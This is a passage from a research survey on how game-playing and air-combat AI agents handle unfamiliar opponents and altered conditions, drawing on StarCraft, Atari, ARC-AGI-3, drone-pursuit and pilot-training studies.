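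In 2023 Huang and colleagues had professional StarCraft players play repeatedly against one agent and encouraged them to try different methods to find its weaknesses, a test AlphaStar had never faced. The agent, ROA-Star, had trained for 50 days in a league like AlphaStar's, with added rewards for scouting. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 games against the same policy. They could watch recordings during the breaks and had a week between the first ten games and the last ten. Two of them chose to be paid by result, earning 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

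ROA-Star drew 10–10 with two of the professionals and beat the third 12–8. It led all three early on, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it and tried more strategies. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could beat it consistently, since it finished with an overall win rate of at least 50% against each of them.

The overall win rate doesn't show what happened later in each series. ROA-Star would have won a best-of-five match against each of the three players, so it must have won at least three of its first five games against each. Two of the players finished level with it after 20 games, so it can have won no more than seven of the last fifteen against either of them. A five-game match like those of December 2018 would therefore have made ROA-Star look better than all three.

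This is the best evidence in either game that professionals can learn to beat a frozen agent more often, but it is thin. If the two sides had been equally strong throughout, ROA-Star would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning all three of those best-of-five matches, so some of the drop may only mean that it was lucky early on. The test also used only one map and one race, and the agent had trained on both for all 50 days, so the players could not test it on unfamiliar terrain.

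Huang and colleagues also arranged games against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player. ROA-Star won the first best-of-three match 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. Five games are too few to show whether herO had learned anything between the matches.

Newer agents for other games, including the 2025 Stratego agent and the 2026 Generals.io agent described earlier, have stronger records against people. In StarCraft, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar's wins over professionals as the milestone. The failures of 2017 to 2019 show what can go wrong with a strong trained policy, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent trained today would fail.

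### Finding a weakness, repeating it and fixing it

Players found weaknesses at very different speeds. The people who used cannon rushes on Battle.net won at the first attempt because they already knew the tactic. MaNa found a weakness in his sixth game against AlphaStar. In the Dota arena, it took hundreds of games before anyone won, even though many teams were trying at once. The rules and the players' skill probably both contributed to the difference. Dota players could use only a small part of the game. AlphaStar faced professionals and some of the best players in Europe, while most of the teams in the arena were far below OpenAI Five's level. A weak player may have the right idea and still lose because the rest of their play is too poor to exploit it.

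There is little sign that winning methods spread. If the team with ten wins had found a simple method, other teams could have copied it, but human wins remained rare over the four days. The method may have required professional skill, or four days may have been too short for other teams to hear about it. An air force has better ways to share a discovery than strangers on the internet, so it might make more use of one.

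Retraining fixed some of these weaknesses. OpenAI Five stopped collapsing when opponents avoided early fights, although this took months of further training. ROA-Star, a different team's agent, scouted a professional's cannon rush in time and withstood it, whereas AlphaStar had lost to the same tactic. However, this was a single game that Huang and colleagues selected for a video. The reader who explained MaNa's warp prism trick thought AlphaStar's ladder agents made similar mistakes months later, even though DeepMind had retrained them. Nobody retried the methods that beat OpenAI Five in the arena on a retrained copy, so we don't know whether more training would have stopped them.

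Training times suggest how long a weakness might go unfixed. The final AlphaStar took 44 days to train, ROA-Star 50 days and OpenAI's second Dota agent about two months. Continuing from an existing policy can be quicker. OpenAI moved its agent to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against OG, having developed tools to continue training through changes to the game. ROA-Star's opponents, by comparison, had three minutes between games and a week between sessions. If fighter agents are similar, pilots who find a repeatable weakness could have days or weeks to use it.

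## Experiments that change the task for people and for AI systems

The result of a match in a game like StarCraft or Dota depends on an agent's speed, its precision and the strength of its opponents, as well as its ability to adapt. A controlled experiment can separate these factors. Researchers let a person or an agent learn a task, change one part of it and measure how much the score falls. The player's reflexes and aim stay the same, so any fall comes from the change.

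A changed task may simply be harder, in which case anyone would do worse. To avoid this problem, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly made games easier. For example, an agent that has really learned to cross a busy road should have no trouble crossing when the traffic stops.

### Fifteen altered Atari games

The code of the original Atari games isn't public, so the team changed values in memory while each game ran. Their collection, HackAtari, holds more than 200 variations.

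The study tested six reinforcement learning algorithms that play from the screen image: DQN, C51, i-DQN, MDQN, PPO and IMPALA. The first four estimate how many points each action will eventually bring, while PPO and IMPALA directly adjust the policy, the rule for choosing actions. Each agent practised the original game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, and then played the altered game without further training.

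The team also recruited 160 people online and excluded those who did not finish, stopped playing or had technical trouble. This left 128 people, eight or nine per game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for another 15. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for high scores.

The table gives average scores before and after the change for people and two of the algorithms. The averages leave out each player's best and worst quarter of games.

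| Game | What changed | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | The player's figure becomes a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix | The player's figure becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling | Only two pins remain | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
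| Boxing | The player turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | A different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
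| Pong | The opponent stops moving after each return | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid | Shooting works only at unavoidable obstacles | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

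PPO outscored people on 12 of the 15 original games but on only two of the altered ones. IMPALA outscored them on 12 of the original games and five of the altered ones. On the altered games, people with a few dozen minutes of practice often outscored AI systems with 39 days of practice.

Some of the rises in the table are misleading, because a change can also make points easier to get. In the altered Bowling game, an agent that pressed buttons at random scored 90 instead of 63, so PPO's 80 was worse than random play. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of random play before comparing:

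change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

The vertical bars keep the divisor positive even when a player starts below random play, as people did in Boxing. 0 means no change, and −100% means the player has become no better than random. By this measure, people improved on 13 games, 11 of them by a wide margin. IMPALA, the most robust of the six, lost more than half of its performance on 10 games.

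### Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The computer-controlled opponent nearly always keeps its paddle level with the ball, so an agent can play well by watching that paddle instead of the ball.

In the altered game, the opponent's paddle stays still after each return until the player has hit the ball back. The player can no longer use that paddle's position to track the ball, but the game is no harder for a person who watches the ball.

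PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Random play loses by 20.62, so PPO's advantage over it shrank from 38.62 points to 5.62, or by 85%. People went from losing by 15.19 to losing by 12.2, so their advantage over random play grew from 5.43 to 8.42, or by 55%. With so few players, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

IMPALA's winning margin fell only from 9 to 6. People adapted better in percentage terms, gaining 55% while IMPALA lost 10%, but they still lost heavily to the opponent that IMPALA beat.

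Only changing the opponent's behaviour revealed PPO's habit. Earlier researchers had mapped which parts of the picture influenced such an agent, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. That looks like sensible play, so the maps alone could not have revealed the habit. A fighter agent might likewise learn to detect a missile launch from the turn that its simulated opponents always made afterwards. It could then miss a launch if a pilot fired and flew straight on, even if the pilot did not intend to trick it.

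Some designs reduce the problem. One PPO agent received a picture showing only where the objects were, and its winning margin in Pong fell from 18 to 12. Agents that chose their actions with decision trees, using lists of objects, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Both kinds of agent handled colour changes well, but most changes to how a game worked still lowered their performance.

### How much of the human result is adaptation

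People did worse on two games. In the altered version of Bank Heist, police cars chase the player constantly, and people's scores fell by about 5% after adjustment for random play. The agents all scored zero. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new maze lowered people's scores by 37% and IMPALA's by 87%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that did not exist in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people had also fitted their play to the training maze, though less completely than the agents.

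The human gains on the other games are harder to interpret because everyone played the altered version last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice, and most were beginners. These players lost to the original Pong opponent by 15 points, while professional game testers in an earlier study beat it by an average of 14.6. People who are still learning would probably have improved in the last 15 minutes even without a change. The study had no second group that kept playing the original game, so its results don't separate practice from adaptation.

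People also kept learning while they played the altered version, but the agents could not. This is a fair comparison if the combat AI's policy is also frozen, but it doesn't show that people adapted at once. A 15-minute session allows many attempts, unlike a dogfight. The players may also have known what to expect, since the sample instructions for Freeway state that all the cars had stopped.

None of this explains the agents' losses, since the agents do not tire and most of the changes made the games easier. The failures also resemble that of the Amidar agent described earlier, whose performance collapsed when one line was already filled in. But the algorithms date from 2015 to 2025, and each agent practised a single game without having to cope with variations. *JAXtari* (2026), a faster reconstruction of the Atari games, lets researchers change rules and objects directly in the code, which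 should make it easier to repeat the test on newer agents.

### What people already know

The people in these experiments had decades of experience with roads, balls and ladders, so their skill at the games did not come only from half an hour of play. The agents had no such experience. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much that experience helps by removing the cues that let people use it.

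The first experiment used a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Nobody told the 40 players what the goal was, but they finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses or other inputs. Another 40 played the same game with the pictures replaced by meaningless textures, and they took two minutes and about 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent designed to explore needed about 4 million inputs for either version. It had no prior knowledge of what the pictures showed, so replacing them didn't slow it down.

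The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Each version had 120 new players, and the layout, the reward and the shortest route stayed the same. The average times were:

| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Ladders need a different sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 |
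| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, useful things look dangerous | 6.1 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues disappear | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the average number of deaths would probably have been higher if they had stayed. Many of those who finished said they had to memorise the game.

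Reversing the arrow keys, or turning the screen on its side so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. People coped better with one broken expectation than with losing nearly all of them.

To check whether the altered pictures were simply harder to process, Dubey and colleagues gave their agent similar versions of the small game. The agent took about as long as before in all but one. The exception was the version in which similar things no longer looked similar. There it needed nearly twice as many inputs, probably because its type of network is built on the assumption that matching patterns mean the same thing.

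Even without visual cues, people learned far faster than the agent. They took about 20 minutes, which is roughly 60,000 inputs at 3,000 a minute. The agent needed millions of inputs for a much smaller game and could not solve the larger one. So people have a general ability to learn, but most of their speed in a new situation comes from what they recognise in it.

Recognizing objects in a game can also make people do worse. In another small game, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

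When a tactic in air combat is new, most of what a pilot knows about missiles, fuel and aircraft usually still applies. HackAtari made changes of this kind, which favour people the most. Pilots should have a much smaller advantage when instruments give conflicting readings or the aircraft stops responding as expected, because those situations are closer to Dubey's masked versions.

### Games with unstated rules

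ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games designed to be new to both people and AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but no instructions, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols but relied on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry, so people can still use their most useful prior knowledge.

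The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco and paid each $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. Ten people tried each game, and it could qualify only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

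To set the human baseline for a level, the testers rank everyone who completed it by the number of actions they used and take the person just above the middle. If four or five people finished, for example, the baseline is the third best. The score for the level is then:

score = (human baseline / actions used by the AI)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI can earn a little extra by beating the baseline on a level, but its total for a game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more because they combine what earlier levels introduced.

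When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best general AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the set reserved for such tests. Testers stop a model after it takes five times as many actions as a human, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. Claude therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

AI scores rose sharply over the next six months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's report on the model. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and carries its notes from one turn to the next. With a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels.

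The two September scores came from the same model on the same games, so memory made much of the difference. The standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its notes, while the other also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this memory even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none". That was 34 percentage points higher than its score with the standard harness at maximum effort. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the standard harness, but the older model finished all six levels with better memory.

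The low scores in March may also partly reflect difficulty perceiving the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes how researchers converted five of the public games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.40% on the reserved set, cleared every level of all five. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the public games are easier than the reserved ones and the conversion changed some puzzles. Still, a system can fail at a new task because it can't perceive the situation clearly, rather than because it can't work out what to do.

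Preparation by developers is another possible reason for the rise. The foundation thinks leading models did well on its two earlier tests partly because their training included many similar puzzles. It deliberately made the reserved ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The benefit of such preparation can be narrow. In an early experiment with a harness that researchers had built around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of another public game but stayed at 0% on a different one.

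Even with that reservation, the September results weaken the argument that only people have the general-purpose reasoning to handle a new situation. In slow games with unfamiliar rules, at least one AI system used fewer actions than most of the people tested.

### A model that reasons and a policy that reacts

The networks inside GPT-6 Astra and a combat policy are both normally frozen during use, but a general model like Astra can still adapt to new situations. It can write down a guess about the rules, test it with an action, and correct it on the next turn if it was wrong. ARC Prize reports that Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. The Lockheed Martin dogfighting agent, by contrast, went straight from observation to action, with no step for working out why an opponent had fired from too far away.

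The ARC-AGI-3 games give a general model all the time it needs, because nothing moves until the player acts and the score counts actions, not seconds or computing. The standard run cost $26,000, or about $470 a game. Some games have an undo key, and a person who gets stuck can restart the level. A dogfight continues while the pilot thinks, and unlike the puzzles, it includes an opponent who tries to mislead the pilot. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could react to a missile in time.

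Developers could have a fast policy fly the aircraft while a slower model judges every few seconds whether the opponent is doing something unusual. That might help most beyond visual range, where pilots have longer to decide than in a dogfight. The slower model would still need accurate sensor data, and the fast policy would have to be able to carry out the slower model's recommendations, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test either requirement.

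### Pilots who meet a familiar emergency in an unfamiliar form

Pilots have taken a test rather like HackAtari. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them three emergencies that every airline trains for: a stall (a loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced these emergencies both in the standard form they knew from training and in circumstances they did not expect.

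The pilots responded correctly and much alike to the emergencies in their standard form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues concluded that the usual training may produce memorised skills that carry over only modestly to other situations. This resembles the agents' problem in the altered Atari games, although the pilots' performance did not fall to the level of random play.

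*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) later tested 20 airline pilots on recovering from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. They knew the procedure in both cases, so the difference came from having to recognise the problem and respond under pressure.

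Psychologists distinguish surprise from *startle*, a brief reflex caused by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise arises when events contradict what a person believes is happening, and it can last much longer because the person has to form a new explanation. A frozen policy has neither reaction, so it responds to an unexpected stall as quickly as to an expected one, though it may respond wrongly.

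Both experiments were small and involved airline pilots, who spend far less time on violent manoeuvres than fighter pilots do. Neither tested an AI system in the same emergencies, so we can't tell whether one would have done better. The results show that experienced pilots can respond poorly to a new version of a known problem, which is why some researchers have tried training pilots with unpredictable scenarios.

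Time partly explains the difference between these pilots and the Atari players. The players had 15 minutes and could fail repeatedly without harm, whereas a pilot in a stall near the ground has seconds and one attempt. Banger adapted only after losing four times in the 2020 match, and in a real war he would not have survived the first loss.

A pilot who springs a new tactic on an AI system is better placed than one who has to respond to a surprise, because the pilot can work out the tactic on the ground, with time to think, and choose when to use it. If the AI system then does something the pilot did not plan for, the pilot has to react under pressure. Human adaptability is therefore likely to be most useful before the fight, but planning on the ground is also the kind of slow work at which general AI models have improved most quickly.

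## What happens when training covers more varied opponents and conditions

When an agent fails against unfamiliar play, its developers can train it for longer or vary its training more. More hours against the same opponents, such as the 102 in Heron's league, don't help with a style that none of them uses. Spending the same hours on more kinds of opponents and conditions makes a new tactic more likely to resemble something the agent has met.

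Video games offer the clearest measurement of how variety in training affects performance. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a set of 16 simple games whose levels are generated by a program. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on few levels usually scored much worse on new levels than on the ones they had practised. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew, although some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close it. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so the improvement came from variety alone.

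In several games, agents' scores on the training levels also rose once there were enough levels. An agent can memorise a hundred levels, but with 100,000 it does better by learning skills that apply across levels. Variety can therefore improve performance on familiar tasks as well as new ones.

However, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. For a fighter agent, that would be like facing a new pilot from a squadron it had trained against. An enemy pilot trying to surprise the agent will look for tactics that squadron never uses.

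### Opponents built to find weaknesses

No program can generate every tactic a pilot might try, so developers train opponents to find new ones. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, learned in a league with three kinds of member, which *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes:

- *Main agents* play against themselves and everyone else in the league. They are the agents that later face people.
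- *Main exploiters* play only against current and earlier main agents. They learn whatever beats those agents, even if it would fail against anyone else.
- *League exploiters* play against the whole league and look for weaknesses that its members share.

DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to a policy that imitated human players. This gave each exploiter a chance to find a new attack, when it might otherwise have kept refining the same one. The league also added variety from human games, using a summary of the first 20 buildings and units that a player made.

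Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the league to see what each contributed. Without the exploiters, the main agents had lower ratings and the league was easier to exploit. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated almost as high as those trained against a mixture of current and past opponents, but they were worse at beating their own older versions, a sign of forgetting that the rating alone would not have shown.

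AlphaStar's exploiters missed some weaknesses. Huang and colleagues later built an agent called ROA-Star and gave each of its exploiters a specific goal. These exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes also suggest that its league had searched too narrowly.

A league takes a lot of computing power because the exploiters need training too. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with one main agent and three exploiters for each StarCraft race, so three out of four learning agents existed only as practice opponents. *TStarBot-X* copied the design with one main agent and four exploiters, but it generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30.

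### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives a before-and-after comparison of human drivers with Sophy, an agent that Sony trained for the driving simulator Gran Turismo Sport. In July 2021, Sophy set faster laps than leading human players on all three tracks. But when four copies of Sophy raced against four human drivers, the humans won by 86 points to 70. Winning a race also required overtaking and defending a position, which depend on what the other drivers do.

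Before a rematch in October, the developers enlarged the network, revised the training, made small changes to its inputs and rewards, and improved the population of opponents. Sophy's team then won by 104 points to 52, raising its share of the points from 45% to 67%.

A driver can practise overtaking from another car's slipstream only when that car is in the right place, which rarely happens by chance, so the developers started some practice runs from such positions. Air combat has the same problem, and a fighter agent could start some of its practice fights just after an opponent has fired from an unusual range.

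The developers changed several things at once, so the October result doesn't show how much the new opponents contributed. After their July win, the human drivers kept their advantage for less than four months, and it may have come more from racing experience than from tactics that were new to Sophy.

### Changing only the choice of opponents

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of varied opponents. Two equally capable small drones fly in a 3.6 by 4.8 metre arena. In the simulator, the pursuer has ten seconds to get within 10 cm of the evader. The team trained policies for both roles over 13 generations, holding the opponents' policies fixed within each generation.

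They compared three ways of choosing those opponents. One used only the latest opponent, another drew equally from all the earlier ones, and the third gave extra practice against difficult ones. In the third method, the chance of meeting opponent *j* was:

*p*ⱼ = 0.7/*N* + 0.3 × *c*ⱼ² / Σ*c*²

Here *N* is the number of opponents, *c*ⱼ is the share of fights the agent fails to win against opponent *j*, and Σ*c*² is the sum of the squares of those shares over all opponents. Suppose the agent wins 90% of its fights against two of four opponents, 50% against the third and 20% against the fourth. It would meet the hardest opponent in 39% of its practice fights, the next hardest in 26%, and each of the two easy ones in 18%. It keeps practising against the easy opponents so that it doesn't forget how to beat them.

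Each method's final policies fought those of the other two methods, which they had never met. A method's score was the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader, so it could not do well by mastering only one role. On average over three training runs, training against only the latest opponent scored 0.27, equal sampling 0.40 and extra practice against difficult opponents 0.59. All three methods had the same amount of training, apart from about 6% extra simulation to measure which opponents were difficult. The comparison somewhat favors the best method, however, because it was the only one that did not have to face its own stronger policies.

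The team then repeated the test from 60 different starting arrangements. The order stayed the same, but the scores fell to 0.15, 0.19 and 0.44. Equal sampling lost more than half its score when only the starting arrangements changed.

Extra practice against difficult opponents also made the pursuer worse at catching a drone that simply hovered. The developers had grouped hovering, circling and figure-eight targets as one opponent. Once the pursuer could catch the moving ones, the whole group counted as easy, so the pursuer got too little practice against hovering targets. Listing the hovering target separately fixed the problem. A pilot could exploit this kind of weakness with very simple flying.

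People steered one of the drones in six of the 42 real flights, and the AI won all six. These flights are weak evidence about human pilots because the people could give only general speed and direction commands, and their pursuing drone never exceeded 1.64 m/s, while the AI evader reached 3.65 m/s.

Developers disagree about which opponents an AI should get extra practice against. In *AgilePE* (2026), another drone-chase study, the pursuer practises most against evaders it usually catches, so that training time isn't wasted on opponents that are far too strong.

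### Air-combat agents and unfamiliar opponents

Air-combat researchers use similar methods, but their tests often use opponents that resemble those in training. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Dogfight Decision-Making for Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with a pool of eight opponents and a program that chose among them. The agent won 62.9% of its fights and lost 32.5% against an agent that had extra practice against difficult opponents. It won only 41.7% against a rule-based opponent, though it lost 16.2%. One reviewer asked for a fuller analysis against different kinds of adversary. Another asked whether the team had built the rival agents itself, which matters because agents from one team and one simulator may share weaknesses.

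In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained agents against stationary aircraft, then random, scripted and learned opponents, and finally a mixture of earlier policies. The agents had practised in pairs but won slightly more often in larger fights of up to five against five. However, their opponents used a policy from the training mixture, and the simulation was two-dimensional and gave both sides perfect information.

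In *An autonomous decision-making method for beyond visual range air combat*, Lv, Wang and colleagues tested an agent against ten expert systems with markedly different tactics. They report strong generalisation and higher win rates than with traditional reinforcement learning. The variety of opponents makes this a better test, but the results show how the agent handles new tactics only if it never trained against those ten systems.

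The source of the variety also matters. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* describes a training pool that starts with a rule-based expert, along with a method for creating altered copies of the agent. These copies probably share many of the agent's habits. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) encourages variety more directly by training opponents one after another and rewarding each for acting differently from the average of the earlier ones. It also tests agents against opponents kept out of training. Developers of fighter AI could run similar tests and keep whole families of tactics out of training, for example by excluding every opponent that fires early.

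Varied opponents also help developers find faults. Pope and colleagues kept separate results for each opponent when they trained the Lockheed Martin agent. If one opponent often drove the agent below the minimum altitude, they knew it needed better low-altitude tactics.

### When a wider pool is unnecessary

Training against old opponents can help, but it takes time away from practice against strong ones. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) reports that simulated sumo wrestlers did worst when they trained only against the latest opponent. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found the opposite in a card game. When agents trained against a pool of their earlier versions, win rates in three tests were 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points lower for one method and 3.7 to 6.1 points lower for another. The paper suggests that the pool might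 make the agents more robust if they trained for longer.

Straka and colleagues trained the Generals.io agent described earlier only against its current version, with no pool of opponents, and rewarded it only for the result of each game. It still beat the two strongest human players, so an agent can beat experts without training in a league. A policy that still chooses partly at random, like the Stratego agent early in its training, can expose its opponent to many lines of play without stored copies. But beating experts is a weaker test than facing an opponent trained to exploit the agent.

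### Varying the physical conditions

Domain randomisation, which MonoRace's developers also used, varies the simulator instead of the opponent. For the drone chase, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues randomly varied the drone's mass by up to 10% from its standard value, its thrust by up to 20%, and its air resistance from half to double the standard value. The policies did not receive these values, so they had to learn to fly in a way that worked for all of them. The real drone could differ from the simulator as long as its behaviour stayed within the range of these variations. The policies flew the real drones without further training, whereas the racing drone Swift had needed corrections from real flights.

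Engineers have to decide which conditions to vary in training. In this case, they fixed the delay before each command took effect at 20 milliseconds and included no obstacles. A longer delay, perhaps caused by interference, would have been outside the training range no matter how many masses and thrusts the policy had been trained on. Wide ranges can also reduce peak performance. For example, a fighter policy trained to allow for a weak engine may avoid a turn that a healthy aircraft could make.

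The BVR Sim experiment shows how much training with one kind of variety helps a policy handle another. Sun and Tan trained one policy on the F-16 alone and another on five aircraft. The policies chose the heading, altitude, speed and moment to fire, while a separate flight controller moved the control surfaces. Each policy flew each aircraft in 960 fights against a fixed rule-based opponent. The table gives the percentage of fights each policy won.

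| Aircraft | Trained on the F-16 only | Trained on all five | Trained on all five, but using the F-16's controller settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 33.5 | 0.8 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 0.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 47.1 | 44.7 |

The F-16 policy's average on the other four aircraft, the 45.5% mentioned earlier, fell to 13.2% with the F-16's controller settings.

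Training on all five aircraft raised the average win rate on those four to 52.7%. It also raised the win rate on the F-16 from 52.8% to 65.9%, even though the F-16 made up only part of the training. The small drop on the F-22 could be due to chance. Only summary results remain from this experiment, so we can't tell how much the gains would vary between training runs.

The right-hand column shows where this variety stopped helping. The policy had trained on the F-22 and the F/A-18, but it won less than 1% of its fights in either aircraft when the controller settings were wrong. The experiment also didn't test whether practice with five aircraft helps with a sixth, though the simulator includes the Swedish Viggen, which could be used for that. Because the opponent was fixed, none of these results shows how the policy would handle new enemy tactics. The simulator's electronic warfare, weather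 and countermeasures are incomplete, so it can't currently provide much practice with them.

### Learning to adapt within a few attempts

An agent trained on a wide enough range of tasks can learn how to learn. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The tasks differ in layout, objects, goals and hidden rules, such as what happens when two objects touch.

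AdA gets several attempts at each task. Its network is frozen during testing, but it remembers what happened on earlier attempts. It might test how the hidden rules work on one attempt, then use what it learned on the next. On new tasks designed by people, it improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players. Training on a larger collection of tasks made it better at adapting.

An air-combat agent trained like AdA might adapt to an opponent that keeps firing from too far away by no longer making defensive turns. But AdA had several attempts at each task, while an aircraft might be shot down on the first. A pilot could also mislead the agent by using one tactic until it adapts, then switching to another.

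Agents built on general AI models get variety from another source, the enormous range of text and images those models have already learned from. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* presented an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. It did better than its predecessor in two games that neither had trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. This shows that experience can carry over to new games, which often share objects and controls with older ones, but it doesn't show how the agent would cope with an opponent trying to confuse it.

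### Pilots also depend on varied practice

Human pilots handle unfamiliar emergencies better after varied training. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) compared two groups of ten pilots who practised control problems in a simulator, using an aircraft model that was largely new to them. One group practised in a predictable order with little variation, and the other practised unpredictable, varied scenarios.

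The varied group took longer to identify the failures during training. But in a surprise test that required the pilots to apply what they had learned, it showed better understanding and performed better. The two groups did equally well in the control tests, so the varied group was not just more skilled overall. With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Like the Procgen agents, the pilots learned something more widely useful when they could not memorise the exercise.

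Air forces apply the same idea to tactics. In *dissimilar air combat training*, pilots fight instructors who fly a different type of aircraft and imitate an enemy's tactics. Before this, crews had mostly practised against their own type of aircraft, which resembles self-play. The US Navy opened its Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, in 1969 after disappointing results over Vietnam. In 1972 the Air Force formed its first aggressor squadron to play the enemy in training, and in 1975 it began its large Red Flag exercises.

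Supporters of this training point to kill ratios, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost in air combat. The Navy's ratio is usually given as between two and four to one before the school opened and about twelve to one in the last part of the war. The Air Force, which had not yet made the same change, stayed closer to two to one.

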